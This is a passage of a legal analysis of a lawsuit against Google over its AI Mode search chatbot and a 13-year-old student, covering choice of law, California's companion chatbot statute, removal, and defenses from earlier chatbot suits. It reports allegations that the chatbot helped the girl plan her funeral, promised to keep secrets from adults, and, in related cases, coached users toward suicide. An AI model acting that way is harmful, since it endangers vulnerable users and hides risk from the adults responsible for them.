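When a federal judge hears a case because the parties come from different states, the judge uses the choice-of-law method of the state where the court sits. California's method has three steps. The judge checks whether the two states' laws really differ, then whether each state has an interest in applying its own law to the dispute. If both states do, the judge applies the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The judge decides each issue separately, so one state's law could govern strict liability and the other's could govern punitive damages.

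Google's best precedent is probably *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). A man who had been exposed to asbestos at work in Oklahoma sued after moving to California, and the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma law that barred his claim. It reasoned that a state has a strong interest in deciding when companies, including those based elsewhere, are liable for what happens within its borders. The same reasoning could apply to North Carolina's interest in a laptop used in one of its schools.

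The family can reply that Google made the important decisions in California. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on damages because Mexico had no interest in protecting California defendants. North Carolina presumably abolished strict liability to help businesses that operate there, not to protect a California company sued in California. But the accident in *Hurtado* happened in California, and Google does business in North Carolina. The family could also cite Google's standard terms of service, which choose California law, though Google may say that its contract with the school governs student accounts.

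*McCann* is the more recent case and its facts are closer, so the two strict liability claims may well fail. The three negligence claims could survive under either state's law, but without the strict liability claims the family would lose the advantage of making Google justify its design.

### The school's share of the fault

The family is suing only Google LLC and Alphabet, not the school. In an earlier case, a California pupil sued both Google and the local school district over a hack during remote learning in the pandemic, according to *Magistrate Dismisses Suit Against Google For Remote Schooling Hack During COVID-19* (Mealey's, 2023). The court in *M.K. v. Google LLC* (2023) dismissed the complaint but allowed the pupil to revise it.

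Emma's lawyers may not have sued her school because they want its staff as friendly witnesses. If it is a public school, North Carolina's rules on government immunity could also have protected it from a lawsuit. Google can still blame the school at trial, because California juries can assign a share of fault to someone who is not a party to the case.

Google could point out that the school required Emma to use the laptop, left AI Mode available and did not tell her parents about it. The school's outdated alert list would matter most if an earlier alert had gone to the wrong person. Google could also ask why her parents did not notice her using the laptop late at night, but jurors may resent a company that blames parents for missing what its product allegedly helped a child hide.

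Assigning part of the fault to the school could substantially reduce what the family collects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a jury awards $200,000 for treatment and $800,000 for suffering, and finds Google 70% at fault and the school 30%. In California, the family could collect all of the treatment costs from Google but only 70% of the $800,000. They would receive $760,000, which is $240,000 less than the full award, because the school is not a defendant. If the jury also found that Google had committed fraud, Google could not use the school's carelessness to reduce what it owed. This gives the family another reason to plead concealment, even though it is hard to prove.

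### Damages for a child who survived

Neither the EdTech Law Center's case page nor its press release gives the amount of damages sought. California does not allow plaintiffs to state an amount in a personal injury complaint, so the lack of a figure does not suggest the claim is small.

Because Emma survived, her parents have no wrongful death claim. Emma can seek compensation for her suffering and for the cost of her emergency evaluation, weekly therapy and any future treatment. If her illness affects her education or ability to work, she could claim for that too. California does not compensate parents for damage to their relationship with an injured child, so most of any award would go to Emma.

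Google could argue that strict liability is meant for physical injuries, and that most of what Emma suffered was psychological. The family's lawyers refer to self-harm, which may have left physical injuries, but they have not publicly described any.

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million for a comparable injury in a case over social media addiction, finding Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta Verdict Sharpens EdTech Litigation Against Google's Chromebooks*. The verdict shows that jurors will hold a company responsible for psychological harm to a young person who survived. The award can't be used to predict what Emma might receive, because her crisis was shorter and allegedly much closer to death. Such a case may also be harder to win when it involves school laptops. In July, a federal judge said she would probably dismiss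 a suit over harmful content on school Chromebooks because of a law that protects online platforms, according to *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026).

The largest sums could come from punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. In California, the family would need clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or oppression. Malice can include a conscious disregard for people's safety. To win punitive damages from a corporation, the family must also tie that conduct to an officer, a director or a senior manager. Pichai is Google's chief executive and Brin sits on Alphabet's board, so proof that either of them knew of the danger and released the model anyway could meet both requirements.

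## The claim under California's Companion Chatbot Law

The family's eighth claim relies on California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect partway through the winter when Emma allegedly used AI Mode. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 243, on October 13, 2025. It is one of the first state laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections written for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. In September 2026, Newsom signed an amendment called Adam's Law, most of which does not apply until July 2027.

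To win, the family must show that AI Mode is a companion chatbot, that the law protects a child in North Carolina, and that Google broke one of its duties under the law after January 1, 2026. The second may be the hardest to show. The EdTech Law Center's public summary cites only section 22601, which contains definitions, so readers have to infer which duties the family accuses Google of breaking.

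### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people communicate with in ordinary language. To qualify, the system must give adaptive, humanlike replies and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition lists "anthropomorphic features" (humanlike traits) and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" as signs of that capacity.

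The law excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. Anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to "a user in the state" is an operator and has the duties in the table.

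| Duty | Whom it protects | Relevance to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis service | All users | Central to the claim |
| Publish details of that protocol online | All users | Easy to check, but hard to link to her injury |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | Might have alerted an adult |
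| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | Known minors, and anyone who would otherwise be misled | Slight, since she called it "ai" herself |
| Remind the user to take a break at least every three hours | Known minors | Depends on how long her sessions lasted |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors | None, on the public allegations |

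A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If Google had no protocol, a judge might count one violation in total, or one for each message in which Emma mentioned suicide and got no referral. With 300 such messages (an invented number), the minimum award would be $1,000 on the first reading and $300,000 on the second.

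Emma's actual damages could be higher than either figure. The right to attorney's fees may matter more, because American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even when they win. The law doesn't replace other remedies, so the family can pursue this claim alongside its product and negligence claims.

### Whether AI Mode fits the definition

AI Mode easily meets the first parts of the definition. It accepts questions in ordinary English, and PBS News reports that it "retains context across multiple questions and answers", so its replies adapt to what the user has written. In Common Sense Media's tests, it offered to keep talking and promised to keep a secret. These replies are more like a person's conversation than a list of search results.

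The law does not define "social needs", but the term's ordinary meaning would include having someone to confide in. Emma allegedly told AI Mode about a depression that "no one knows" about, and she wrote of "yapping" with it. Her messages show that she wanted company or comfort, while Gemini's replies would show whether the product could provide it.

The most doubtful part is whether AI Mode can sustain a relationship across interactions. If an "interaction" is one message and its reply, AI Mode qualifies whenever it uses something the user wrote earlier in the same session. If an interaction is a whole session, AI Mode qualifies only if it carries something over from one session to the next. The wording of the break reminder requirement favors the second reading, because the reminder is due every three hours during "continuing" interactions, and no single message lasts that long.

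That reading could help Google. By April 2026, AI Mode gave personalized answers only to adults, and some schools' settings left students with no saved history. Each of Emma's chats may therefore have started with no record of the last one, even though she came back every day.

The family has a good answer in Adam's Law, which keeps the 2025 definition of a companion chatbot but requires operators to turn off memory of past conversations for children by default. If a chatbot needed that memory to count as a companion, an operator could avoid the rest of the law by following this rule. Google could respond that a chatbot with its memory turned off is still "able" to remember, but that the student version of AI Mode may have had no such memory.

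### The argument that search is different

Google's best argument is that AI Mode's purpose is search. It appears in a tab beside News, Images and Shopping, and people generally open it to find something out. Two legislative committees described companion chatbots in terms that don't sound like a search engine. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, describes them as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate friendship or romance, and meet social needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) calls them "designed for sustained social interactions".

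Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* similarly distinguishes apps built to feel like a best friend from an assistant that proofreads a school essay. Google can also cite the exclusion for "productivity and analysis related to source information", which could describe a feature that summarizes web pages. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an exclusion only for customer service bots, so legislators added the broader wording later, presumably to protect useful tools.

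But the exclusion applies to a bot used "only" for the listed purposes, and Emma allegedly used AI Mode for something else thousands of times. The other listed purposes, such as internal research and a business's operations, also suggest that legislators were thinking of workplace tools.

Law firms have read the statute differently. Bass, Berry & Sims writes that it exempts "transactional or utility-focused bots", but the firm's examples are single-interaction chatbots for customer service and similar tasks. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before Newsom signed the bill, warned that it could cover a chatbot with a mainly business purpose if people could also use the chatbot for companionship. The firm gave "study buddy" chatbots on education platforms as an example.

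The family's reply relies first on the word "capable" in the definition, which does not require a company to have designed or marketed its chatbot as a friend. Committee analyses from 2026 are also weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025. The other exclusions suggest that the definition is broad, because legislators saw a need to exclude some voice assistants and video game characters. A game character that can discuss self-harm does not qualify for the exclusion.

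When Newsom signed the law, CalMatters (2025) reported that it would apply to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Senator Steve Padilla wrote both that law and Adam's Law, which uses the same definition. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after what *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, calls coaching by ChatGPT. If general-purpose assistants fell outside the definition, Adam's Law would not cover the product that inspired it. AI Mode holds the same kind of open-ended conversation as ChatGPT, so Google would need to explain why putting it inside a search engine takes it outside the definition.

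Google's lobbying may also interest the family's lawyers. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company has pushed for loopholes in state legislation. This suggests Google sees a risk that broad definitions will cover its products, but it is not an admission that this law covers AI Mode.

On the wording alone, AI Mode probably qualifies. The main doubt is whether it could sustain a relationship from one session to the next.

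### What would count as a violation

Google says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. If these safeguards amounted to a protocol that included crisis referrals, and Google published the details, it could argue that it complied even if the safeguards failed in some of Emma's chats. The law requires a protocol "for preventing" dangerous content, but does not explicitly make the operator liable for every dangerous reply.

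The history of another bill, AB 1064, supports that reading. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom vetoed it. Google can argue that the family is trying to use SB 243 to get what the vetoed bill would have provided.

The family can answer that an operator does not "maintain" a protocol it does not follow. If the chat log shows that AI Mode answered Emma's message about planning her funeral without referring her to a crisis service, Google would have trouble showing that it met the minimum requirement. If AI Mode gave a referral each time, the family would have to argue that the harmful replies around the referrals also broke the law.

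AI Mode's high referral rate in Common Sense Media's tests suggests that it had some protocol by May 2026, though not necessarily in January. Common Sense Media also found that some of Google's AI answers recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed permanently in 2023. A referral to a disconnected suicide hotline would be unlikely to satisfy the law.

The publishing duty is easier to test, since an archived copy of Google's website could show whether the company had published AI Mode's protocol. But a missing web page probably did not injure Emma. The required notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is a more promising basis for the claim. If AI Mode had displayed it, a teacher or parent might have noticed that Google Search included a chatbot. Her school had already blocked two other chatbots and might have blocked this one too.

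### What Google knew about her age

The break reminder applies only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor. Emma's school account would have been labeled under 18 by default, and Google already used that label to change what students saw in Search.

Google could reply that the label was a presumption about everyone at the school, including teachers, and not knowledge about one student. That argument is weak for a company that sells accounts to schools. It would be stronger if the school had turned off "Search and Assistant", because Google might then have handled Emma's searches without using her account. Emma also wrote that she was a teenager, but the law leaves open whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

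Other laws and bills are clearer about when a company counts as knowing a user's age. According to a California Legislature analysis, under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act a developer that receives a signal of a user's age range is "deemed to have actual knowledge" of it, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill that applies when a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. A school account would probably meet that standard.

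This question may make little difference to Emma's claim. The lawyers have not said publicly whether any of her sessions lasted three hours, and the suicide protocol, which matters much more, protects users of every age.

### A user in North Carolina

The law covers companies that make a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Google offers AI Mode in California, so it is an operator if AI Mode qualifies as such a platform. The parties will dispute whether an operator also owes the law's duties to people in other states.

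Read literally, the text helps Emma. Only the definition of an operator mentions a user in California. The duties refer to "users", and any "person" injured by a violation can sue. The Legislature could easily have limited both the duties and the right to sue to Californians.

But California courts presume that a state law does not apply to events outside California unless the Legislature intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime that nonresidents worked in other states, even though their employer had its headquarters in California. Emma used AI Mode on a laptop in North Carolina, so Google can argue that her case is similar.

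*Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999) is a helpful precedent for the family. The court let investors outside California sue under the state's securities law because the alleged market manipulation had happened in California. Emma's lawyers could argue that Google's failure to maintain a protocol also happened in California, because a company makes that decision at its headquarters.

Both readings are reasonable, but "a user in the state" suggests that legislators meant to protect people in California, which gives Google a slight advantage. If Google wins on this point, the claim fails even if AI Mode is a companion chatbot.

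### Before and after January 1

The main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and nothing in the law applies them to earlier conduct. California courts also presume that new statutes are not retroactive, so the family cannot recover under this law for anything Google did in December.

| Period | Alleged events | Can the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Emma's heavy use and her crisis begin | No, but the chats can serve as background |
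| January 1 to February 12, 2026 | The chats become more frequent | Yes, if AI Mode and Emma are covered |
| February 13 to March 17, 2026 | She starts the "Funeral" document and exchanges thousands of messages a month | Yes, on the same conditions |

The most serious dated allegations come from the last 33 days, well after the law took effect. Google's release of Gemini 3 Flash in December also does not exempt it, because the law bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users without a protocol, regardless of when the chatbot was released.

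Damages are harder to divide between the periods before and after the law took effect at New Year. The family's lawyers wrote in their press release that December "marked the onset of a severe psychological crisis", and Google could quote this to argue that Emma was already ill before the law imposed any duty. The family would need evidence that later violations made her worse. The funeral planning, the suicide note and the emergency evaluation all came after New Year, which supports the family's case, but an expert would still have to judge how she would have fared if AI Mode had complied with the law from January.

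### What Adam's Law changes

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, with support from OpenAI. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, addresses many of the complaints by Emma's lawyers. From July 1, 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose a child, discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The default time limits for children will be one hour per session and two hours per day.

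None of these rules applied to Emma's chats. Google could even cite them to argue that the Legislature would not have needed to add them if SB 243 already prohibited the same conduct.

The new law might not have alerted Emma's parents either. Lecher reports that operators must notify parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law gives operators a choice. When a threat is credible and imminent, they can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis line. A school account may have no linked parent account. A separate rule requires operators to notify a parent, where practicable, if they know that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the chats.

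Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. The deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties, and the text has no clause to protect pending lawsuits. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a case about a teacher's dismissal, the California Supreme Court held that repealing a statute without such a clause generally ends pending cases that depend on it. Google could therefore ask the judge to dismiss any part of Emma's claim that relies on one of the deleted duties, the break reminder. The family could argue that the Legislature replaced the duty rather than abandoning it. Emma would lose little if Google won on this point, because the suicide protocol requirement remains in force.

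### The PolyBuzz lawsuit

Another family may have more to lose from the deletion. In *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, Barmann (2026) reports that a California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology in Los Angeles in early December. Cloud Whale makes PolyBuzz, an app that offers conversations with millions of AI characters. The woman's nine-year-old daughter allegedly found it through a YouTube ad and downloaded it from Google's app store, although the store rated it for users 17 and older. According to the lawsuit, she told the chatbot she was under 13, but it sent her sexual messages.

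The mother alleges negligence, product liability and a violation of California's chatbot law. The chatbot claim almost certainly relies on SB 243, because the main child safety duties in Adam's Law have not taken effect, although Barmann writes that the law was enacted this year.

PolyBuzz fits the definition of a companion chatbot much more easily than AI Mode does. The child also lives in California and allegedly stated her age. But it is hard to say whether Google is an operator, because another company made the chatbot. The mother would have to show that Google makes an app "available to a user in the state" by advertising it and distributing it through a store. In Emma's case, Google runs the product itself.

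The duty to protect known minors from sexual content is an obvious basis for the PolyBuzz claim, and Adam's Law deletes it, among others. The duty was already narrow, covering only explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A chatbot could describe a sexual scene to a child without clearly violating it.

No judge has interpreted the law in either case. The PolyBuzz suit began in state court, where an appeal could produce a ruling that binds other California courts. If Emma's case stays in federal court, the judge would have to predict how the California Supreme Court would read the law, and state judges could disagree.

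## The defences open to Google and the rulings in earlier chatbot suits

Google's only reported response is a short statement to AFP. Its arguments in other lawsuits are a better guide to what it will say in court, especially those from May 2026 in the case over Jonathan Gavalas's death. Before a judge considers those arguments, the two sides may have to settle which court should hear the case.

### The move to federal court

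Law360 reports that the case moved to federal court in California on November 4, two days after the family filed it. Only a defendant can make that move, so Google, Alphabet or both must have done it. Public accounts don't state the legal ground, but it was almost certainly diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. The family lives in North Carolina, and both companies have their headquarters in California. All eight claims rest on state law, and a federal defense, such as free speech, would not be enough to move them to federal court.

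A company sued in a state court in its home state usually cannot move the case to federal court. Diversity jurisdiction exists to protect outsiders from local bias, and Google is based in Santa Clara County. Under the forum defendant rule, a diversity case cannot be removed if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued.

The word "served" leaves a loophole because service, the formal delivery of the court papers to a defendant, can take days. A company that watches court dockets can remove a new case before the papers arrive, a tactic known as snap removal. The two-day gap in Emma's case fits that pattern. Federal appeals courts in New York, Philadelphia and New Orleans have allowed snap removal because it follows the wording of the statute. Trial judges in California have disagreed with each other about it, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals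 court above them, left the question open in *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024).

The family's 30 days to object ended on December 4. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who misses that deadline cannot raise this objection later. Published reports do not mention a motion to send the case back to state court.

Google often removes suits from state court to federal court. Over two days in April 2026, it removed nearly 50 California privacy suits about Chrome's incognito mode and indicated that almost 1,900 more could follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Seeks Relief From 'Incognito Mode' Suits in Federal Court* (2026).

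One advantage of federal court for Google is that a civil jury must be unanimous, while in California state court nine of 12 jurors can decide the case. But the family may do better in federal court on its product claims, judging by two rulings in lawsuits over social media addiction, though neither binds the judge in Emma's case. In October 2023, the state judge in charge of those lawsuits threw out the product liability claims and kept the negligence claims, according to *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A month later, the federal judge with similar cases let families pursue design defect claims, Courthouse News reports.

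### *Gavalas v. Google*

The Gavalas case is the closest guide because it involves the same two companies and the same family of AI models, and it is in the federal district that covers Santa Clara County. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the father alleges that after his son upgraded to a more advanced version of Gemini in August 2025, the chatbot he came to see as his wife sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport, then encouraged him to end his life.

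*Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, 2026) reports allegations that the man expressed doubts several times and worried about how his death would affect his family, and that Gemini told him to leave letters and videos to say goodbye.

According to AI Law Wiki, the father claims that Google's systems raised 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence on his son's account and that no intervention followed. If the systems also flagged Emma's messages, Google would find it harder to argue that it could not have detected the danger. Emma's lawyers could ask for any such flags in discovery.

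In mid-May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the father's complaint describes design choices but is really about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Mealey's reports that Google also argued he had alleged no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law. The latest reported filing is the father's response in June.

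The case first went to Judge Virginia DeMarchi, who dismissed *Bogard v. TikTok*, the suit over tools for reporting harmful videos. Her reasoning in that case favors Google, although it concerned videos made by people other than TikTok.

Google has not publicly raised any of four likely defenses in Emma's case. The table shows where they have come up before.

| Defense | Where it has come up | The family's likely reply |
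|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's words are not a product | Google, in *Gavalas* | The claims concern the system that produced the words |
| The words are protected speech | Google, in *Gavalas* | Free speech does not excuse an unsafe design |
| Section 230 protects online services | Google, in *Bogard* | Google's own model wrote the replies |
| Emma's own acts caused the harm | OpenAI, in *Raine* | Google could foresee that a distressed child would persist |

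### Words and products

Google's argument that chatbot replies are not a product resembles one long made in cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit ruled that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Google can argue that, by the same reasoning, a chatbot's advice on a eulogy is not a product.

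Part of the same ruling could help Emma's family. The court accepted that navigation charts can be products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. AI Mode resembles both the guide and the charts. It produces prose, but Google also designed it to recognize dangerous requests, and the family alleges that this part failed.

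Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the chatbot app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, even if the words in those conversations ultimately caused the harm.

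Conway's distinction could still exclude a claim about a particular reply, so Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates the decision when it says the ruling held that Character.AI's language model is a product. Her reasoning would still help Emma, because a missing safeguard is a design flaw even if the resulting harm reached the child as text.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as laws, because a large damages award can silence a speaker as effectively as a ban. According to MLex, Google argued in *Gavalas* that courts have declined to apply product liability to ideas partly to avoid "difficult" First Amendment questions. Character Technologies made its First Amendment argument more directly in *Garcia*. In its January 2025 motion, excerpted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the case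 with failed suits over music, films, television and video games.

One of the best-known of those suits was *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court found that the songs were protected speech and did not incite anyone to imminent suicide. Emma's case differs because Osbourne did not know who was listening, whereas Gemini was replying to one child, who had allegedly told it that she was planning her own funeral.

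Conway refused to dismiss *Garcia* on free speech grounds because the companies had failed to show "at an early stage of the case" that the Constitution barred the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech yet. Tech Justice Law Project's summary, "The First Amendment does not apply here," is again too strong, because the company could have raised the defense later with more evidence.

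Lawyers for Gavalas's father make the boldest argument, that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all," as quoted in MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). This would be hard to accept without limits, because a law that banned chatbots from criticizing the government might then raise no First Amendment problem, even though people would lose something they wanted to read.

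Emma's family could accept that some of Gemini's output deserves First Amendment protection and still argue that helping a child plan her suicide does not. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide. But it upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even when the assistance consists only of words. By that standard, practical information about a method is much easier to penalize than a bleak conversation. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, though, and it concerned a crime that required intent.

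The family could also base its claims on Google's decision not to give schools a switch for AI Mode, rather than on what Gemini said. In August 2026, a federal judge in California told Google, Meta and TikTok that algorithms that pick "interesting" content for a feed are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Google's decision about the switch is even less expressive than a feed.

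Google is already defending another suit over its AI's output, *Starbuck v. Google*, which a Delaware judge refused to dismiss on July 24, 2026. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that the company's AI made false and defamatory statements about him (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Defamation has always been an exception to free speech, so the ruling has little bearing on negligence claims, but it suggests that judges won't reject a lawsuit simply because an AI wrote the words at issue.

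### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason lawsuits against YouTube over the content of videos rarely succeed. In *Bogard*, Google argued that the law protected YouTube even if its moderation was imperfect. DeMarchi dismissed that case without letting the parents revise their complaint again, Courthouse News reports.

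Section 230 can also defeat claims about school laptops. Tech Policy Press describes two earlier Chromebook cases that the EdTech Law Center brought against Google. In *Z.G. v. Google*, a predator allegedly victimized a ten-year-old through the messaging service Discord. *M.C. v. Google* is the Utah family's suit over pornography on a school Chromebook. Dinzeo reported that a federal judge said in July she was likely to dismiss a Chromebook suit under Section 230. The report didn't name the suit, but it was probably *M.C.* In both cases, other people had supplied the harmful material, and the families argued that Google should have kept it off the laptops.

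Emma's lawyers allege that Google's own model produced the harmful replies. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it created or helped to create. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law might not cover text an AI generates. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it tried to have *Garcia* dismissed, and press summaries of Google's motion in *Gavalas* do not mention it either.

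Google has a slightly stronger defence for AI Mode than it would for the Gemini app, because AI Mode draws on web pages to write its answers. If Emma asked about depression and AI Mode repeated a list of symptoms from a health website, Google could argue that the website had provided the information. The test in the leading Ninth Circuit decision, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), is whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Repeating a list of symptoms probably would not be a material contribution, but telling a 13-year-old that the list showed she had a severe disorder probably would be.

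Links are different because they lead to other people's pages. If AI Mode had sent Emma to a forum where users discussed suicide, as it did with a tester who wrote about feeling like a burden, Section 230 would probably protect Google from liability for what she read there. But the published allegations are that Gemini itself gave her help with a funeral and advice on secrecy.

### Emma's own acts

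A defendant can escape liability if someone else's independent act was the real cause of the harm. OpenAI has made this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought in a San Francisco state court in August 2025 after his death. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, pointed to its terms of use and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A December 2025 Washington Post headline, reposted by the copyright blogger Currier, put the number of suicide warnings at 74. The two counts may use different definitions of a warning, but both show that a chatbot can issue many warnings without ending the conversations.

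Google has hinted at a similar defense by mentioning safeguards against attempts to bypass its protections. But an act that the defendant could foresee generally does not break the chain of causation, and Google built those safeguards because it expected some users to try to get around its protections.

California has an older rule about suicide, from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant is not liable for the suicide of someone who could still understand and control what they were doing, but can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse. The rule fits Emma's case badly, because her father stepped in before she attempted suicide. Her claims concern the months of despair and self-harm before that evening, which would be injuries even if she had never written the note.

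Jurors have also held companies liable despite a young user's own choices. In the Los Angeles social media case, Google and Meta failed to overturn the $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. She had opened the apps herself thousands of times. The causation dispute in Emma's case is more likely to depend on whether she was already ill than on whether she kept typing.

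### What the earlier cases decided

The ruling in *Garcia* is the most important so far, but it came at the first stage of the case. Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and let most of her claims go forward, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Emma's family instead claims negligent infliction, which does not require outrageous conduct.

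In *Garcia*, Google argued that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had not created or managed the app. Conway still refused to dismiss Google from the case at that stage, partly because of allegations that it had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Google cannot make the same argument against Emma's family, because it developed the model, built it into Search and ran the service.

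Seven months after the ruling, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement ends a lawsuit by contract, normally without an admission of fault. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling remains an early opinion by one trial judge in another state, which California judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

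The settlements are also poor evidence that Google expected to lose. A company may settle to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of internal documents. Federal rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that the defendant was at fault.

*Raine* was still pending in early November 2026, when AFP listed it among the wrongful death suits OpenAI faced. A verdict could make it more influential than *Garcia*, because it concerns a general-purpose chatbot and is in a California court.

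| Case | Who was harmed | How the person reached the chatbot | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A 14-year-old who died | A character app he used by choice | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| *Raine* | A 16-year-old who died | ChatGPT, which he used by choice | Pending, November 2026 |
| *Gavalas* | A 36-year-old who died | The Gemini chatbot, which he used by choice | Father's response to Google's motion, June 2026 |
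| *Emma Doe* | A 13-year-old who survived | AI Mode, which appeared in Search on a school laptop | Removal to federal court, November 2026 |

The school laptop weakens any defence based on consent. OpenAI could point to terms that Adam Raine had accepted, but Emma's parents say they did not know their daughter had access to a chatbot. But Google could blame the school, which chose the device and controlled the account. None of the earlier cases involved a school in that role.

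Emma did not go looking for AI Mode, but this matters less than her lawyers suggest, because she still had to click on it and then returned for months. It is more useful against the free speech defense. Character Technologies based that defense on its users' wish to read what its characters wrote, and Google would have to make the same argument about a girl who asked the chatbot how to stop using it.

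Emma's survival changes the evidence most, because she can explain what she read, what she believed and why she kept going back, which nobody can do for the three people who died. Google's lawyers would also be entitled to question her under oath about the worst months of her life. Her parents may want to spare her that, which gives them a reason to settle even if their case is strong.

### Safety changes after March 2026

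Google upgraded its AI search in May 2026 and announced its new school settings in November. Whether jurors can hear about these changes may depend on which court tries the case, because federal and California evidence rules differ.

| What the later change would help prove | Federal court | California state court |
|---|---|---|
| Google was negligent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| The design was defective, under strict liability | Not allowed | Allowed |
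| Users needed a warning, under strict liability | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A safer design was feasible, if Google disputes it | Allowed | Allowed |

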